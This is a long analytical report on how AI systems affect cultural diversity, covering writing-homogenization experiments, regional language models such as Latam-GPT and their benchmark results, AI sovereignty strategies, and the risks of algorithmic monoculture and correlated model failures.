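The rise in similarity has an effect size of 0.44, meaning that average similarity rose by 0.44 of the usual spread between pairs of texts. Researchers generally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. To see who moved towards whom, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who used AI in one country with people who wrote alone in the other. AI moved the Indians further towards the Americans' natural style (0.22) than it moved the Americans towards the Indians' (0.12). It also made texts more alike within each country, by 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

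The change was mostly in how people wrote. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as a festival and pizza or sushi first as a food, but most Indians ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. The differences in the last two rows of the table are too small to mean much with so few people. However, the Indians' descriptions of their own choices became vaguer. For example, one who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps, while one who used AI liked the festival "because of the lights and sweets".

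Texts can be expected to become more alike when one program writes about half of each. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the rise in similarity, because they treat every pair of texts as independent although each text appears in many pairs. The title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) suggests another possible objection, that the similarity measure reflects text length. Length probably does not explain this result, since the texts in all four groups were about equally long. Better grammar doesn't explain it either, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

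The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three awkward emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first email alone and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and the other indirect and full of apologies. The researchers then counted apologies, hedges and polite requests per hundred words.

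Without AI, the Japanese used more of these than the Americans. Both groups moved towards the style of the draft they were given, and each moved furthest when the draft was in the other culture's style. Americans became more apologetic with an apologetic draft, and Japanese writers became blunter with a direct one. So the effect does not depend on anything special about Western culture. People keep much of what a draft gives them, so whoever writes the draft influences the final text, whatever culture the draft comes from.

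Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so the shift in an ordinary office would probably be smaller. They also noticed that three commercial models wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese employee who asks in Japanese may therefore get a draft closer to local custom than the direct one used in the experiment.

Other research also suggests that AI changes style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the core content stayed the same while the writing became simpler and more uniform. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that competitors' entries became more alike in syntax with AI, but found no comparable narrowing of the solutions they tried. Ideas can become more alike too, though. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers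 who could see AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other.

### Telling a model where the user lives

The easiest remedy is to name a country in the prompt, a simple form of what Sorensen and colleagues call steering. It works well if the aim is to describe public opinion. When Daryani and colleagues named the country, the average error fell from 0.49–0.62 units to 0.15–0.24. One global model can therefore describe opinion in Iran, Nigeria and the Netherlands fairly accurately and distinctly, which weakens the argument that each country needs its own model.

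The models portrayed some places more accurately than others. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five with the largest errors. Three of the four models exaggerated countries' self-expression values, the Chinese model most of all.

The models' pictures of countries are also out of date. On average, they best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. Among ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only 45 to 68 per cent of the movement. For six countries whose values had changed direction, the models reproduced the change in only 4 of 24 cases. A young woman in a fast-changing country who asks for advice "as a Thai" or "as an Indian" may therefore get advice that reflects the values of her parents'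 generation.

Naming a country can also produce stereotypes. Jeripity Venkata found that when users wrote in Japanese or said they were from Japan, all three models gave more group-minded advice than the surveys justified. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old images of Japan in the training data. That may be right, but the models may also have been less wrong than the survey scores suggest. The scores make Japan more individualist than the United States, partly because Japanese people accept divorce and are not very religious, but someone can be irreligious and still put the family first.

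Naming the user's country in the prompt affected the advice more than writing in the country's language did. Users who named their country in an English prompt got roughly the advice they would have got in their own language. When language did matter, its effect differed between models. With the country named, using the user's own language instead of English made Claude's advice more group-minded and Gemini's more individualist. A company therefore can't assume that translating its product will adapt the product's values.

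### Local fine-tuning and local models

If prompting gives a dated or stereotyped picture, a model built in the country might give a better one. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing six models built for India with six global ones. They used the values map, 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and questions about customs, such as whether a guest may eat with the left hand.

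The Indian models did no better than the global ones. On values, the average American matched Indians more closely than any Indian model did. Local training sometimes made a model less Indian than the global model it was built on. Prompts designed to bring out Indian knowledge hardly helped either. These results seem to conflict with those of Daryani and colleagues, but most of the models in *Fluent but Foreign* were much smaller and older. Daryani and colleagues also asked models for a whole country's spread of opinion, which may be an easier question.

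The researchers then had 115 Indians write about the same four topics as in the earlier experiment, with suggestions from an Indian model or a global one. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or more exotic. *Fluent but Foreign* attributes this to a shortage of text that reflects Indian life, especially in the first and largest stage of training. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, may enable it to use Hindi without much changing the assumptions about marriage or bosses in its answers.

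Chinese companies train large models from scratch, so their models should be a better test of what full control can do. The evidence conflicts. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models with Chinese and American participants on a moral questionnaire and the World Values Survey. Overall, the models' answers were more like the Americans', and the moral questionnaire showed no sign that Chinese models were any closer to the Chinese participants. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates, prompted each model in its home language, and found that two Chinese models taken together closely reflected Chinese values. Qwen did so consistently, while DeepSeek was more like the American models on hierarchy.

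The choice of language and questions may explain the conflict. Either way, the country a model comes from doesn't reliably predict its values. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different countries may resemble one another because developers use overlapping data, or because they train on text written by other companies' models. If so, a government could own the data centre, employ the engineers and train the model from scratch, but because the training text was similar, still get much the same answers as from foreign models.

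Training on better local data is the most promising remedy but also the least tested. *Fluent but Foreign* cites earlier work in which training on culturally representative text worked better than prompts about identity. A proper test would compare what users write with two copies of one model, only one of which was trained on a large body of writing by local people. If the copy trained on local text did better, that would be a good argument for collecting such text, whoever trains the model on it.

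Even a successful local model would not remove all homogenisation. The 2024 experiment found that AI made Indians' texts more alike, and a model with a single Indian default could do the same. It might preserve the differences between India and America but reduce those between Kerala and Punjab.

### From texts to cultures

All of these experiments measure answers or texts, but a culture also includes how people raise children, bury their dead and treat their parents. An office worker can have a program write her emails all day without changing how she looks after her mother.

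The experiments are also short. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that research on AI-assisted writing has usually covered single sessions or limited samples. Agarwal and colleagues did not check how their participants wrote a month later without the suggestions. The participants might have returned to their old style at once, but years of accepting suggestions might change what sounds natural to people. Recipients might change too, if blunt emails become so common that people in Tokyo no longer find them rude.

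Older evidence gives some reason to doubt that shared media quickly make people's values alike. Daryani and colleagues cite research that found values around the world diverged over the past four decades, even as films, television and the internet spread across borders. Individualism rose in nearly every society, but at very different speeds. AI could have a stronger effect than films did, because it answers personal questions and supplies words that people use as their own. The World Values Survey cannot yet show whether AI has this effect, because nearly all the fieldwork for its latest published wave was done before chatbots became popular.

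To find out whether shared AI systems make cultures more alike, researchers would have to follow people for years and record what they do as well as what they write. For example, they would need to know whether families who consult a global model move their parents into care homes more often than similar families who consult a local model or none. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users would not be enough, because heavy users may be richer, younger and more likely to live in cities, all of which affect how people care for their parents. Online surveys have a further problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues encountered when they looked for human metaphors. If respondents let AI write their answers, the answers could become more alike even if the respondents' cultures have not.

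## Whether regions can build their own AI, and how different the results are

Several regions have built their own language models since 2023, so there is now some evidence about what they gained. Latin America's Latam-GPT is the most useful case because its backers promised both independence and cultural difference, and an outside researcher has compared it with the American model it started from.

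### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with backing from 65 institutions in 15 countries. *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) lists the funders as the Chilean science ministry, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF). *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Tech Policy Press) puts the small initial budget at about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF.

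CENIA could not train a large model from scratch on that budget. Instead, it took Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on about 300 billion tokens of Latin American text that CENIA had permission to use, a step called continued pre-training. CENIA then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, computation rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so CENIA's continued pre-training took about 2 per cent as much computation as Meta's original training.

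Omar Florez, one of Latam-GPT's developers, has worked out what starting from scratch would take. The slides in Florez (2026), *LatamGPT*, use a standard estimate:

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, this comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. According to the slides, 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do the work in 39 days. This is optimistic, because each chip would have to run at about twice its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers usually use for training. At 40 per cent of that peak, a good rate in practice, the job would take about six months. The model would also be trained on less than a seventh as much text as Llama.

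Latam-GPT also depended on American companies in other ways. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. The team also made Copuchat, a public chatbot that collects training data and runs on an OpenAI model. Levy Daniel complains that speakers at the launch presented the project as a step towards sovereignty but hardly mentioned Llama and Amazon, and never mentioned OpenAI.

In June 2026, NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* quoted a CENIA engineer, Eugenio Herrera-Berg, who admitted the contradiction and said the team wanted to train later versions without Amazon's cloud. By the end of October, Latam-GPT was running on Microsoft's cloud instead. CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT* reports that Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in Azure credits, which expire in February 2027. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026)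 adds that CENIA gets computing time but no cash, and that the agreement does not settle the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model.

This dependence is fairly mild. CENIA holds a copy of the weights, so it could move to another cloud and keep its model, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. But it relies on somebody else to pay for the computers.

### What the regional training added

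CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights on 1 June without any test results, so the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) compares the model with Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and the Chinese Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages.

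| | Latam-GPT (70 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Qwen3.6 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional knowledge | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, regional knowledge | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, general reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

CHOCLO has 104,847 questions about topics like Latin American food, wildlife and traditions, and another AI model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Araujo thinks Latam-GPT won because the regional text contained facts that the other developers' training data lacked. That may explain its lead over Llama, but the lead is only 1.9 points. Llama, which was trained without CENIA's text, still beat Gemma by more than six points, perhaps because Llama is over twice as large. CENIA also created CHOCLO, so some questions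 may come from the same material as the training text.

On Trueque, a set of 500 human-reviewed questions, Latam-GPT answered 13 more questions correctly than Llama, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma easily beat both.

Latam-GPT scored 16 points lower than Llama at general reasoning. Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. He cannot confirm this, because CENIA has not released the version from before fine-tuning, and he ran nearly every test only once. The 1.9-point gain on local questions does not make up for the loss unless users ask almost entirely about local matters.

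These tests measure knowledge, which is only part of cultural difference. A model can correctly list the ingredients of a Peruvian stew and still give advice about care homes that reflects Californian values. Nobody has published evidence that Latam-GPT's advice reflects Latin American values better than Llama's does.

Few people seem to be using LatamGPT. In late July 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 891 downloads. The project's much smaller program for estimating how predictable a text is had about 1,980 on the same page. These counts leave out anyone who uses the model through another company's servers, but they are no evidence that Latin America has switched AI suppliers.

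CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, does not expect it to. In La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial*, he says leading models hallucinate 20 to 40 per cent more when they answer questions about Latin America than about richer regions. He wants Latam-GPT's data and tests to help other developers fix this, and hopes the model will soon be obsolete. Nvidia's head for the region, Marcio Aguiar, told the same newspaper that Latin America should adapt existing tools rather than build everything from scratch. CENIA did adapt an existing tool, so the two men disagree less than they appear to.

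In a second essay, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that the regional data will outlast the model, because developers can add it to any future system, for instance as a reference the system can search. Good regional tests would last too. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes LatamBoard, a public site where anyone could run Latin American tests on any model. It would sort the tests by task, then field, then variety of language, since a model that handles Chilean Spanish may not handle Colombian Spanish. A government could use such a site to choose between foreign suppliers, even if it never trained a model.

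### Singapore, Switzerland and India

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 to serve Southeast Asian languages. It then switched to adapting other developers' models, first American ones and, from late 2025, also a Chinese one. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025, along with the code and details of the data. The Indian company Sarvam began in 2023 by adapting Meta's Llama 2. It then trained a small model of its own, adapted a French one, and in February 2026 presented larger models trained from scratch.

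| | Latam-GPT | SEA-LION | Apertus | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | CENIA, development banks, Chile's government | Singapore's government | Swiss public institutions | Private investors, with state help for computing |
| **Data** | Latin American text, about 300 billion tokens | Southeast Asian languages and English | 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages | Indian languages, English and code |
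| **Computing** | American clouds | Rented machines with Nvidia chips | Public supercomputer with Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips through a government scheme |
| **Base model** | Llama (United States) | At first its own, then Llama, Gemma (United States) and Qwen (China) | Its own | At first Llama (United States), later Mistral (France) and its own |
| **Test results** | Small gain in regional knowledge, large loss in reasoning | Among the best open models of its size on AI Singapore's own regional tests | Close to open-weight models of similar size, by its developers' account | Strong in Indian languages, by the company's account |
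| **Use** | 891 downloads shown in July 2026 | Indonesian companies built Sahabat-AI on it | Swisscom offers it to businesses | Voice services for India's national identity scheme |

Except for Latam-GPT's, the results in this table come from the models' own developers, who tend to choose tests that suit their models. The table still shows that a region can train a reasonably large model if it has a few thousand good chips and people who know how to use them. Spain has done this too. The *ALIA-40b Model Card* describes a 40-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens of code and text in 35 European languages. Its licence lets anyone reuse it commercially, so no foreign company can set conditions on what Spain does with it.

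It is less clear that training from scratch makes a model culturally different. The tests of Chinese models described earlier gave conflicting results, and developers everywhere draw on much of the same public web.

Adapting a model seems to help most when the original is very weak in the language. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* reports that Poro 2, an 8-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama to Finnish, matched a newer 70-billion-parameter Llama in Finnish. AMD sells chips and helped build Poro 2, so it has an interest in the result. *Latxa* (2024) describes a similar adaptation of Llama 2 to Basque, using only 4.17 billion tokens. The largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on tests of Basque proficiency and Basque language and literature, but did worse on most other subjects. Llama was already good at Spanish, which may be why CENIA gained so little.

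The second version of Latam-GPT could therefore be more valuable than the first if it concentrates on neglected languages. Exame's *Nheengatu ou Bororo* (2026) reports that it will include Quechua, which millions of people speak in the Andes, and that researchers in São Paulo were choosing between two Indigenous languages of Brazil. American companies have little commercial reason to serve these languages. But a language with few written texts may not provide enough material for a general chatbot, so a translator or a speech recogniser like Te Hiku's may be a better use of the money. CENIA and its partners have already started building a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island.

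### Who runs the building

A country that owns its model still needs data centres to run it. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment and 56 per cent of investment in AI. On average, an American-run project cost about four times as much as one run by another operator. A map of data centres by country would not show this American share, because all the projects are outside the United States.

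If an American company operates a data centre in Frankfurt, German engineers may be unable to keep the service running without the company's staff and software. Some governments buy a system isolated from the supplier's other customers. But Shrivastava notes that the hardware, its built-in software (firmware) and the programs that divide work between machines may still be under foreign control.

Governments also face a legal risk, which Chatham House identifies as a growing reason for them to want their own clouds. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can order American companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French permission. He said he could not, but added that it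 had never happened. Having a French company operate the same building would remove most of this legal problem, though not the dependence on foreign chips.

The study measures projects and money, so it cannot show how much control each operator has. A strict contract can give a government the right to inspect a foreign-run data centre and take it over in an emergency, while a locally owned company may do nothing without its supplier's advice. A government can find out how much control it has by asking its own staff to run the service for a week without the supplier's help.

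### Four ways to get AI

Shrivastava describes four choices for countries, from owning the whole AI stack to renting. She estimates that owning it all, the most ambitious choice, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and leave a country with worse technology, years late. The European Union comes closest to trying this, with a plan to put about €200 billion into AI infrastructure, but it still relies on American cloud companies.

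A country can instead own only the computing power it needs for sensitive work, as Canada plans to do, and run other countries' models on it. This protects a tax office or a hospital from being cut off only if it also has a downloaded model to run.

India puts more emphasis on a third choice, adapting existing models to local languages, laws and public services. This costs much less than building every layer. It is also the most direct way to make AI fit local life, because a farmer who cannot read needs a voice service in her own language far more than a chip made in India. Some Indian developers have also trained new models, so the choices can overlap.

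The cheapest choice is to buy a localised service from a global company, which runs the machines inside the buyer's country. Shrivastava considers this the most practical route for many developing countries. That may be true for work that can stop for a few days, such as helping pupils with homework. But the supplier or its government can end the service, as the United States showed in June 2026, so it is a bad choice for an emergency call centre unless another system is ready to take over.

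A country that rents AI can still set conditions for its suppliers. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined policies in 135 countries and found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to deliver it. A health ministry could require it by contract, paying the supplier only if the system passed a test in each national language. A large buyer could insist on such terms, but a small one might get no bids.

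### Carnegie's four futures

How much a regional model is worth depends on what else is available. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment set out four possible futures for "middle powers", meaning countries with some influence over AI but much less than the United States or China. The futures differ in how fast the best AI improves and how large the frontier premium is.

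Carnegie calls the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy and prevent rivals from training cheaper models on their systems' answers, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington would probably restrict access to the best models. The other futures are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", which presumably describe the remaining combinations in the order below. The last column is an inference from the two variables, and Carnegie's own advice may differ.

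| Future | Progress | Premium | When a regional model makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | As a backup for essential services, since it cannot keep up |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | As a joint project, which has time to narrow the gap |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Seldom, because a better open model will arrive before it is finished |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Often, because a good local adaptation stays useful for years |

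The Carnegie researchers warn that the pace of progress and the size of the gap are connected, since huge spending on computing could increase both at once. They also think a strong position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, while the value of a regional model varies a great deal.

The best evidence on the premium is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. ORF Middle East claims that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work and much cheaper than American ones. Anthropic found that China's Kimi K2.7 could spot the same software flaws as Fable, which also suggests a small premium, at least for that task.

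But a model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. If AI improves twice as fast, a three-month lag means missing twice as much progress. Epoch AI's estimate also predates the release of Mythos in 2026, and it depends on benchmarks, which developers of open models may train for. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights. The evidence therefore fits the two futures with a small premium better than the others, but a government would be unwise to assume this will last.

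Regional models can also be outdated by the time they are released. Latam-GPT was built on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, nearly two years before CENIA published Latam-GPT's weights. Gemma 4, with less than half as many parameters, scored 37 points higher on reasoning. A hospital in Lima that wanted protection against a cut-off would have done better to download Gemma. A regional model is worth the trouble only if it beats the best free model at something its users need, and the best free models improve every few months.

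### Pooling among middle powers

Many analysts think middle powers should share the costs of building AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that in 2024 they released 73 leading AI models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. It proposes that the European Union start a club with countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, partly to look for other ways of building advanced AI. If one worked, it might cost less than imitating the leaders.

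The policy researcher Anton Leicht takes the most demanding position, arguing in *The Moonshot* that a country which wants real independence has to compete with the best systems, and that cheaper plans are "sovereignty theatre". According to Tom Reed's account of his views, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models together, roughly 900,000 times Latam-GPT's initial budget. His argument for competing at the frontier depends on three disputed premises, which he sets out himself: slightly weaker models will not be good enough, the United States will be an unreliable supplier, and no cheaper method of building AI will catch up.

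If the open-weight lag stays short, the first premise fails for most purposes. The coalition could also spend all its money and still come third. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends the less risky approach of using a country's own weaker models and contracting with several foreign suppliers for the best ones.

Other writers want the coalition to build less or to bargain first. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the leaders, which would limit what the leaders could charge. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* calls for national models that run continuously as backups while countries keep using American AI for most work. The blogger guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that allies should first pool their chokepoints in the supply chain and use them to demand access. For example, the Dutch company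 ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A threat to stop ASML's sales would be serious, but the Netherlands would bear much of the cost if other members asked it to follow through.

Forethought's newsletter proposes a friendlier bargain, in which a country offers an American AI company land and electricity for a secure data centre in return for guaranteed access. The guarantee would hold only as long as the US government was willing to honour it. A country can also side with a larger power. Chatham House notes that this is quick and cheap, but that the country may have to accept the larger power's standards and values even when they conflict with its own.

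Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* offers Airbus as a precedent for pooling resources. European manufacturers could not match the American aircraft companies separately, so they combined. The result is encouraging, but it came slowly. Britain's government pulled out in 1969, before the first plane had flown, and Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An AI coalition would have to agree more quickly on who makes which part, because a language model can be out of date within a year, while an airliner sells for decades.

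Latin America is trying out resource pooling on a small scale. A survey reported in La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* found 17,330 graphics chips in the region's computing clusters. Brazil has 87.7 per cent of them and Chile 2.1 per cent, or about 360 chips. The two countries have agreed to train the next Latam-GPT together. This gives Chile access to far more computing power, but Brazil will have more leverage if they disagree about the data or the release. A more basic problem, which Levy Daniel raises, is that CENIA has not explained how it will fund the project in future or keep its contributors involved.

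Pooling can make the members more independent of the United States and China, but it doesn't make the AI more Japanese, French or Indian. Twelve countries that share a base model would have to compromise on its default rules, and each would then have to do its own adaptation, just as it would with Llama.

### Independence and difference come from different layers

A country gets the most independence for its money by downloading a model that its own staff can run on machines they control, even if the model came from a rival power. Making its own chips would give it more security, but hardly any region can do that, and all four projects in the table use Nvidia chips. Training a model from scratch helps mainly if foreign developers stop releasing good ones or impose a bad licence. Apertus and ALIA are sensible insurance against this because they keep the necessary skills in Europe. None of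 these options does much to change how a model answers personal questions, such as a son's question about his mother.

Cultural difference has to come from the data, behaviour rules and applications. So far, the clearest gains are in languages that large companies neglect. For a widely spoken language like Spanish, the measured gain from local training is small and concerns factual knowledge. Behaviour rules are a more reliable way to change a model's advice, since a developer can directly instruct it to suggest that users consult the whole family first. But a ministry can write those rules for Llama as easily as for its own model.

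None of the four language-model projects has yet shown that it is independent and produces distinctive results. Apertus has a strong claim to independence, but its developers cared more about openness, lawful data and coverage of many languages than about a Swiss outlook. Latam-GPT has distinctive data but borrows almost everything else. Sarvam may come closest, since it trains its own models for Indian languages and the government uses its services, though outside tests would have to confirm that its answers differ from those of a global model. Te Hiku has achieved more on both counts, because a speech recogniser for one language is small enough for a broadcaster to build and run.

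A larger region might combine foreign base models with its own data and tests, as AI Singapore does with SEA-LION. AI Singapore kept its local data and tests when it moved from American base models to a Chinese one, so it could continue the project with some extra work if a supplier withdrew. A region could keep two recent open-weight models from different countries on its own machines and spend most of its budget on text, tests and rules that it can reuse with the next model.

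## Whether many separate AI systems are safer than one

Whether many AI systems are safer than one depends on how often they fail together and how far the harm from a single failure spreads. A region that keeps two open-weight models from different countries has some protection if one supplier withdraws, but much less if both models make the same mistake on the same day.

### How a better shared system can make everyone worse off

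A monoculture is a large area of one crop, which a single disease can destroy. Computer scientists speak of "algorithmic monoculture" when many people base their decisions on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected shock will make all those decisions wrong at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock. Its users can end up with worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than anyone's own judgement and each user gains by adopting it.

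In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on a ranking from a shared algorithm. The recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm, but they make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

Suppose the firms are two hospitals looking for a surgeon among three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. In one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for each hospital's own panel and 2.2 for a shared AI system, a panel puts the excellent surgeon first 57 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent. The table gives a hospital's chance of hiring the excellent surgeon.

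| | The other hospital uses its own panel | The other hospital uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **This hospital uses its own panel** | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| **This hospital uses the AI** | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each hospital does better with the AI whatever the other does, so both will adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 per cent chance of hiring the excellent surgeon, down from 44.2 per cent with their own panels. When the AI wrongly ranks her last, both hospitals miss her. With separate panels, the second hospital might notice her even if the first overlooked her. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver has a reason to use it.

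The loss in this example is small, as it is in two others that Kleinberg and Raghavan give. In one, each of three firms gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. In the other, which has two firms, the total falls by about 4 per cent. But the loss can be much larger. If some workers cost a firm more than they produce, the best possible total can be positive while firms that share the algorithm end up with a negative one. Under another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some conditions sharing helps. The result shows that a more accurate shared system can do harm, but not that it usually does.

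*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that if every worker is worth at least what they cost and no firm would gain by switching its source of advice, the firms together get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and algorithms there are. The bound follows from two cases. If other firms have already hired people who would be hired in the best arrangement, and those people are worth at least half of its total, the bound holds. If not, more than half of that total is still available to firms that switch, one at a time, to the source of advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm would gain by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least that much.

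The result offers limited reassurance, since losing half of everything would be terrible. It also holds only if each source of advice is more likely than not to pick the better of two candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the sources are biased enough, the loss has no limit. A shared model that consistently underrated surgeons who trained in Nigeria would break this condition, and every hospital that used it would make the same mistake.

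The result matters most when regions choose from the same pool. If ten governments use one model to decide which experimental vaccines to fund, a good vaccine that the model underrates may get no money from any of them. The theorem does not apply to flood warnings, because one region's accurate forecast takes nothing away from another's.

### Ten regions with a 5 per cent risk

A simpler calculation is more useful for disasters. Suppose ten regions use AI to run their power grids, and each region's system has a 5 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. The regions could share one system, use ten systems that fail independently, or build ten systems on the same base model, so that half of each region's risk comes from that model and half from the region's own work.

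| | One shared system | Half the risk shared | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten regions fail | 5% | About 2.5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least four fail | 5% | About 2.5% | 0.1% |
| At least one fails | 5% | About 25% | 40% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With independent systems, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. The expected number of failures is the same in every column, because each region still has a 5 per cent risk. Independence spreads failures out, so more years have one failure and almost none have ten.

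Separate systems are safer than a shared one when disaster requires all of them to fail, but more dangerous when a single failure can harm everyone. If one of ten regional power grids fails, its neighbours can send electricity and engineers, but nobody can help if all ten fail. Help from neighbours matters less if a terrorist uses one region's AI to design a pathogen that spreads around the world. If each system has a 5 per cent chance of allowing this, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent with one shared system and about 40 per cent with ten independent ones.

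The calculation also assumes that a shared system is no safer than a regional one. Ten regions that pooled their money could afford more testing. If this reduced the risk to 1 per cent, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Independent systems would then be preferable only if ten grids failing together were more than fifty times as bad as one failing alone. This might be true of power grids, but probably not of a system that helps officials fill in forms.

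### How often AI models fail together

Systems developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and people with similar training make similar mistakes.

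Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a region that wants two excellent systems as backups for each other.

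Random choice is too low a standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get a question wrong also tend to pick the tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by measuring how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Some correlation remained after this correction, even between the models that differed most.

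Tieman and Markou also asked which kind of difference makes shared mistakes less likely. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and ran them through a program that compresses files by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers shrink more when the program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately, they share patterns. They removed the effect of how often each character appeared, so the comparison depended on the order of the text. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions.

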